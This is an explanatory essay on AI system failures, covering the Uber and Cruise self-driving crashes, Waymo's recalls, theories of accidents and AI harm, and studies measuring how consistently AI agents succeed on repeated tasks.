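The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was alone in the car, and a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before the impact. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover.

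But the NTSB also treated her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely needs intervention. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the video. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones.

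Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed its poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This seems fairer than blaming the operator alone, because Uber had made her the only protection during the one second when the software did nothing, and it had evidence that operators were not always watching.

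After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the delay. In the company's simulation of the accident, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber knew which accident the software had to avoid, the result shows that engineers could correct the faults they had found, but not that they had found all of them.

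### Two impacts in San Francisco

The second accident began with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two reports that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one on the technical causes.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour, and its driver fled. The impact put her in the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

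The law firm's report says that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but points to several opportunities the Cruise car missed. While the woman was still crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software stopped tracking her reliably.

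The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car would have missed her if it had braked immediately. It sent the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Few people react faster than that, so a human driver who responded only when she entered the lane would probably have hit her too. But a driver who had just seen her struck in the next lane might already have been braking.

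### The pull-over

The Cruise car alone caused what happened next. It ran over the woman with a front wheel and stopped. Its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, partly because the car's body blocked the laser sensors' view of the area where she was. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over and reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that makes another crash less likely. So it began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman trapped underneath.

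The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body resisted the movement, which made one of the wheels spin, and the software responded by stopping the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is sensible after another car scrapes a door, but here it was dangerous because the diagnosis was wrong, as with Ariane 5's shutdown rule. The technical report found no hardware or software failure in the car. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

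Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. Because the Cruise car had misread the collision, this rule would have prevented the dragging only if it also made the car wait when unsure what it had hit. Waiting can also block traffic, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for answers. But cars would make requests after collisions much less often than at dark traffic lights.

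Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to regulators. It later dismissed many of its leaders, cut 24% of its workforce and shut down its public service for a long period.

### Waymo's recalls

Neither accident shows how often driverless cars fail. Waymo's record is more useful for that, because the company has run a large fleet for years and has had to report its defects. Its recalls change the software or where the cars may drive, so the cars rarely need to go to a repair shop. The recall form has a field for the percentage of vehicles with the defect. A carmaker with a batch of bad bolts might enter 2%, but Waymo entered 100% on both the flood and construction-zone recalls described below, as expected when every car runs the same software.

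Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix a few minutes apart. Both cars ran the same software, which misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo issued another recall in June 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, and one in May 2025 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, mentions that the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. This may have been part of the cause, since a car designed to get out of a bus's way might move when the law requires it to stay stopped.

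Waymo had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates. A year later the regulator began to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said the update was complete. The update clearly did not end the problem, though comparing the incidents before and after it is a little unfair, because the period since the update is long and the fleet has grown. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026.

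The next recall followed an incident on 20 April, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

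The cars also repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated all its driverless cars by the end of June.

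The problem recurred in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had restricted where the cars could go. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that none of these 11 cases led to a collision or an injury.

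Waymo filed a second recall on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. In May, a car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once they had passed, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, the software did not retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

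In all three companies' cars, the software failed to retain information that the sensors had supplied in time. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions, Cruise's lost track of a woman just after detecting that another car had hit her, and Waymo's did not retain an order to stop. People assume that someone who disappears behind a van is still there, but designers have to build that assumption into a driving system or train the system to behave as if it were true.

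### How often the cars crash

Despite these recalls, crash figures suggest that Waymo's cars drive more safely than people. By the end of June 2026, they had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (357 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

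If 55 fewer serious-injury crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's cars had about three. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the totals are about 435 and 78. Three is a small number, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Even if Waymo's long-run average were nine, about the highest compatible with a count of three, the reduction would still be about 85%.

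The figures come from Waymo, which chose the method of comparison. Waymo says an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, published in a scientific journal, also found large reductions, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. All the comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

Other limitations matter more. According to Waymo, an earlier edition of the figures used human crash rates for surface streets only, so the figures may be a poor guide to safety on the freeways where the cars drove into closed lanes. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober and careful driver would be harder to beat. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that its death rate matches that of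 human drivers, and 271 million miles is still slightly less than that.

An average over past miles also can't rule out a rare failure that many cars share. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, so next year's total will probably resemble this year's. Waymo's total could jump if one fault affected hundreds of cars on the same afternoon. In one harmless example, seven cars passed the same kind of cones in one day.

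Even with these reservations, strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes on city streets than human drivers are. They also make mistakes that few people would make. A fleet can have many recalls and few crashes because a recall identifies a kind of mistake, while a crash rate measures how often mistakes and bad luck end in harm.

### Complexity, control or development?

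Several theories try to explain accidents in which the parts work. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best known one after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Leveson attributes component interaction accidents to the same two features. Managers of such systems face contradictory demands. Tight coupling requires central control, because trouble spreads quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the details.

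The Cruise accident fits half of Perrow's account very well. The car moved again after a twentieth of a second, which left no time for anyone to intervene, and the people who could have understood the situation were in Arizona. Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable fits less well. A rule against moving after a possible collision with a person would have prevented the dragging, however the person came to be there. Nobody had to foresee the exact sequence to write such a rule, though Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about expecting a car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. In Tempe, Uber had even trained its operators for the event that its software did not account for.

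Leveson reaches a more hopeful conclusion by treating safety as a problem of control. In her account, every controller, whether a program, a person or a company, acts on a model of what it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because one of them has an inaccurate model. Regulators control companies, and companies control the operators and designers who control the machine, so an investigator has to check every level.

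In the Tempe crash, information was wrong or missing at every level of control, from the software to the state. The software registered a bicycle in the next lane. The operator looked up only about a second before the impact, and the software's alert came 0.2 seconds before it. Uber had video of its operators but seldom watched it, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing. The NTSB did not use Leveson's model, but its list of causes covers the same levels. In the San Francisco crash, the software classified the collision as a side impact, and the remote staff received their information too late.

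Roel Dobbe applied this approach to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on where people use it, whom it affects and which institutions oversee it. The Tempe crash supports his argument. Software that accounted for jaywalkers would probably have saved the pedestrian, but the lone operator would still have had to handle the next unforeseen hazard.

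Investigators can describe nearly any accident as a loss of control after it has happened, so a good fit is only modest evidence for the control model. The model is more useful as a checklist for designers than as an explanation that evidence could refute.

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines how armed forces buy and develop software. It argues that Perrow and his critics concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. Those critics include researchers on "high reliability organisations", such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine force, who believe that experienced staff and a strong safety culture can prevent such accidents. But in the article's view, designers have made most of the decisions that matter before a system enters service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in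 the concept stage.

Military projects typically follow a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build and finally test the system. Users can comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. This can lead to confusing controls, undiscovered hazards, and known hazards that nobody fixes. An Army psychologist said an insect could change the settings on an early Patriot missile control panel by landing on it, but the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

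The article tests its theory on three accidents, including the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. For contrast, the article examines software that the US military used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where developers worked with users in short cycles and reduced the risks. It uses the Patriot's clock error to argue against rival theories. According to the article, the accident at Dhahran was not "normal", because specialists understood the cause and had a fix, and a better Army culture would not have prevented it, because the problem was the gap between the Army and its contractor.

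That explanation only partly applies to driverless cars. Uber wrote the software it tested, so no contractor separated the programmers from the operators. Yet the design still did not account for what the operators knew about jaywalkers, which suggests that information can get lost within one company almost as easily as between two. Waymo is harder for the theory to explain. It runs its own cars, reviews incidents within days and updates the whole fleet in weeks, which is close to the kind of development the article recommends. It still had to recall its cars twice in five months because they entered closed freeway lanes. Quick updates let Waymo respond before anyone was hurt on those freeways, but they did not ensure that the first remedy was the right one.

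Of the three approaches, Leveson's explains the most about these cases. Perrow's idea of tight coupling explains why the Cruise pull-over was so hard to stop, and the development theory explains why known faults can remain until release.

### Systems that never worked

All three theories start from a system that normally works and explain why it failed. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues object to that starting point in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that many AI products do not do what their makers claim, and that critics and regulators who debate a product's ethics often take for granted that it works. Some products attempt something impossible, such as telling from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Others have engineering faults, break down in real use, or do much less than advertised.

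The objection applies well to the first sepsis alarm, which missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its poor performance can be explained without a theory of complex interactions. The objection applies partly to Tempe, because Uber's software had never been able to anticipate jaywalkers. But Uber called the system developmental and did not claim that it could drive without supervision.

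The objection does not apply to Waymo, whose cars work in most conditions and fail in particular ones. A buyer should therefore first ask whether a system works at all, and consider the other theories only if there is good evidence that it does.

### Harm without a failure

Some harm involves neither an accident nor a defective product. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied reports from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 cases. She used more than 200 cases to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

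Three of the six are unintentional. *AI failures* come from errors, malfunctions or bias, and *failures of human oversight* occur when a person and a machine together miss what one of them should have caught. Tempe involved both, and Hoffmann notes that such overlaps are common. *Integration harm* is an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting, even when the system works correctly. Suppose a chain of shops uses a program to set staff hours one day ahead. The program forecasts customer numbers accurately and managers check its rotas, but employees can no longer arrange childcare. No part has failed, and there is no accident to reconstruct. Dobbe's version of the control model could cover this case, but only if someone had decided beforehand to protect predictable hours.

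The other three are intentional. Theories of accidents were never meant to explain them, and better testing for errors would do little to prevent them. Some developers build systems to do harm, such as apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Some users misuse a system built for other purposes. For example, people in antisemitic online groups labelled pictures of portable ovens as baby strollers for Jewish families. Google's image search matches words to the text near a picture, so it was working as designed when it ranked these pictures at the top. Attackers can also interfere with a system to make it behave harmfully.

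Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. The database can't fully support that conclusion, because simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places, so they would produce many incidents even if each use carried little risk.

The database also depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Hoffmann warns that its proportions may not match those in the real world and that dull cases, including integration harm, are probably under-represented. Gradual harm, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, seldom appears. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer meant to cause harm, and Hoffmann counts doubtful cases as unintentional.

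Detailed investigations have a different bias, because they usually follow the worst accidents. Cruise's reports also excluded safety engineering from their scope, and passages in the published technical report are blacked out.

A list of incidents omits how often people used the systems without harm, and this is its most serious gap. Someone who read only the reports of Waymo's cars passing school buses and driving into closed lanes would probably conclude that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, whose ordinary crashes rarely make the news. Comparing them requires the number of miles driven, and few makers of other AI systems publish an equivalent figure.

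## Have more capable models become more dependable?

AI models have clearly become more capable, in that they can finish work older models could not do at all. Anyone who wants to give them that work without checking the results also needs to know how often they fail at a task they have already done once, which an average success rate doesn't show.

### Once or every time

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

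1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%,

but the chance that all five succeed is only

0.8⁵ = 33%.

Researchers call these two measures pass@5 and pass^5. A programmer who can run the agent five times and test each result automatically needs only one good program, which this agent will almost certainly produce. An airline that uses the agent to handle refunds needs every attempt to succeed, because each one affects a different customer.

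The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent could reach 80% by always solving the same 80% of tasks and always failing the rest. Both measures would then be 80%, and the agent's owner could learn which tasks not to give it.

Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of those remaining tasks on any attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed on about 66% of all the tasks, and all five would succeed on about 34%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the figures would be 97% and 3%.

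### Long tasks and the value of noticing mistakes

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error in 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it cannot correct errors and any one of them ruins the result, it would have to make no more than about one error in 950 steps to succeed at the 100-step task 90% of the time.

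But an agent can correct many of its mistakes. If it mistypes a command, it gets an error message and can try again. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine of every ten, it leaves an uncorrected error in only 0.1% of steps, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's peer-reviewed paper on time horizons, attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

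Correction works only if something reveals the error while it can still be undone. A failed software test reveals an error in time, but a refund paid to the wrong customer may go unnoticed for weeks. An agent that misread its instructions may also check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures whether dependability has kept pace with capability. It tests 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

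The models were tested as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which can involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contain errors, so the models were tested on only the other 26.

They divided reliability into four dimensions:

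- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar actions and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Each agent did every task five times.
- *Robustness* is how much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the names and formats of the data that the tools used.
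- *Predictability* is whether an agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. After each task, the agent rated how confident it was.
- *Safety* covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking, and how much harm this could do. Another language model judged the violations.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

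To score consistency of outcome, they take the share p of an agent's five runs at a task that succeed, calculate

(2p − 1)²,

and average the result over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, a single odd run out gives 0.36, and a split of three to two gives 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. An agent whose runs were pure coin tosses would average 0.2 rather than zero, because five tosses often come out lopsided. An earlier version of the study gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, until readers pointed out the mistake.

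### Better in some ways, little changed in others

The same team runs Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes every agent's scores. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Same outcome on every run | 0.80 | 0.85 |
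| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The largest gains are in *calibration* and in following rules. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that when it says it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, and that the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

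Even when an agent is well calibrated, a user may not be able to tell which answers to check. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its right and wrong answers. The table's fourth row shows how well each agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, using the same AUC as for medical models. Both agents score little better than chance. Recent models have generally improved on this measure on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest do worse.

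Agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the agents kept between 76% and 96%. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while a misread instruction produces no such message.

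Outcomes became only slightly more consistent from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

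The consistency score understates one kind of progress because it counts failing a task every time as consistent, which is largely why the least accurate agent scores 0.80. With five runs per task, the scores in the table imply that this agent solved at most about 10% of tasks on all five runs, while the most accurate agent solved between 61% and 75%. Success every time is the measure that matters most to the airline, and by that measure the better agent is far more dependable. Its rate is also higher than the 33% calculated earlier for five independent attempts, each with an 80% chance of success. But its result still varied between runs on somewhere between 16% and 23% of tasks.

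### How far these results reach

With only 26 customer-service tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. An agent whose true accuracy on such tasks is 80% would typically score about eight points too high or too low on a set of 26, even if it did each task the same way every time. Running each task five times reduces the noise between runs but doesn't make up for having so few tasks. Small differences between neighbouring models on τ-bench therefore mean little, though the broad trends across 15 models are more trustworthy.

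The researchers also used one agent design for each benchmark. Different software around the same models could give different results, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The study's definition of reliability also involves choices. A team that wanted varied ideas from a brainstorming tool would not count variation as a fault, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to weight the measures differently or leave some out.

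### Why the same request can give different results

The researchers tried to remove the most obvious source of variation, a setting called *temperature*. A language model scores every possible next word or piece of a word, then chooses one. At a high temperature it often picks lower-scoring options, but at zero it always picks the highest, so the same request should produce the same answer.

In practice, the calculated scores can vary slightly. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's chips keep more digits, but they perform an enormous number of additions and don't always do them in the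 same order. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing and on how the chip schedules its work.

These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may diverge. For an agent, that word could be part of a command, so the next step starts from a different result.

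Not all of the variation in the study came from rounding. Users could not set the temperature on models that reason at length before answering, so the researchers left those models on their default settings, which may include deliberate randomness. Users who choose a higher temperature because it gives better answers may see more variation than the study measured.

The idea of a design fault is harder to apply to AI agents because their behavior can vary from run to run. Ariane 5's two guidance units ran the same code on the same data and failed in the same way. Two copies of an agent given the same request may not fail in the same way. A second attempt sometimes works where the first failed, but this helps only when someone can tell which attempt was right.

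### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's usual time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original study, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones. The gap has been both larger and smaller since then.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
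|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours or more | about 4 hours |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the source of the values for Opus 4.5, notes that the model's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. This was the clearest sign that capability was moving ahead of dependability. The 80% horizon then grew about ninefold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, in measurements METR published less than five months apart. Changes in method may explain part of that growth, because METR enlarged its task set in between and corrected a mistake that had made earlier 80% horizons too short.

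If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Opus 4.5 it was about a tenth. The model failed more short tasks and solved more long ones than a constant error rate would produce, because some tasks are harder for a model than their length suggests.

METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers to each model's results: the 50% horizon h, and a slope β that determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then

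h × (1/4)^(1/β).

This makes the two horizons depend on each other in odd ways. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The model's few failures on these short tasks had therefore made it look more capable at the 50% horizon and less dependable at the 80% horizon.

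The estimates also have wide margins of error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is very uncertain.

Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. One of the time-horizon study's main authors, in a post on its limitations for METR (2026), warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. He adds that METR can't estimate a 99% horizon from its current tasks, because that would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds,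 but an estimate so far from most of the data is unreliable.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. The growth in the 80% horizon is evidence against the strongest version of Marcus's claim, but he is right that nobody has measured the trend at 95% or 99%.

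### Shorter horizons at work

At the same success rate, AI agents handle much shorter tasks in companies' own work than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. He finds that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

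The comparison is not quite fair, because it involves different models and different ways of timing tasks. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. That could turn four hours into about 24 minutes, which is much closer to Naam's figures. But Naam compares the companies' figures with higher estimates for newer models and finds gaps of 33 and 41 times, which a tenfold difference in speed cannot explain alone. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much ordinary work.

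TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, by contrast, finds that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Both findings can be true because agents can get much better at long tasks they used to fail while still making occasional mistakes on short ones, and those mistakes hold down the 80% figure.

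### Will enough capability solve the problem?

Until models are nearly perfect, two of them can have the same accuracy while one fails on a known group of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The first is much easier to use safely. Some people think reliability needs no separate study, because a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect model would be reliable, since it would always be right and could truthfully report complete confidence, but they consider this irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

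Their reply is right about what users need to know, but it doesn't show that capability and reliability are unrelated. In their own data, the more accurate agents were usually better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and the most accurate one solved far more tasks on every run. The 80% horizons and OpenAI's figures also show that models now succeed more often at work of a given length. But greater capability has not reliably improved agents' ability to identify their own failures.

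ShellBench, a more recent benchmark, has produced similar results. It tests agents on everyday jobs involving email, calendars, receipts and chats, with outdated information and phishing messages mixed in. Each agent does every task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still missed at least one safety requirement.

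Some of these failures recurred across runs. In 79.5% of attempts at one ShellBench task, agents failed to account for someone having to pick up a child from school. A consistent mistake like this is easier to find in testing than an occasional one, but it will affect most people who make the same request.

Capability has also advanced unevenly. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none useful.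 Training has improved models most where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so progress there may not carry over to work that needs judgement.

Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* uses Rabanser and colleagues' results to argue that AI is unreliable now, and also claims that it will remain so. The results support only the first claim. They cover two years in which, the researchers suggest, developers may have trained models for calibration and safety but not for consistency. If developers start training for consistency too, it may improve as calibration did.

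The reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads its code before using it, but unacceptable in a system that pays refunds without review. A company that removes the reviewer because the agent has improved from 80% to 90% may let more mistakes reach its customers than before.

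## Can such failures be repaired or guarded against?

Developers can often correct a mistake once they know about it, but retraining the model to fix it can introduce new ones. They therefore have to retest the whole model after each repair, and they need safeguards against mistakes they haven't found.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

A mechanic who replaces a worn part expects to restore the machine's old performance. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to outperform the one before. A new release may be better on average but worse at some tasks the previous one did well.

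Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 1,000 cases. A *regression* is a case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 30 of the new version's 70 mistakes are regressions. The two accuracy figures would be the same with any number of regressions from 0 to 70. If the new version's mistakes fell at random across all the cases, about 63 of them would be regressions.

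Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs. Because the copies were about equally accurate, replacing one with another could introduce errors on up to 8% of the photographs while correcting errors on about as many others.

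A regression can do more harm than a mistake the model has always made, because users may have learned to trust the model on such cases. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate update can make a person and a model perform worse together if the model starts making mistakes where the person doesn't expect them. They also tried penalising new mistakes more heavily in training, which reduced regressions but could lower overall accuracy somewhat.

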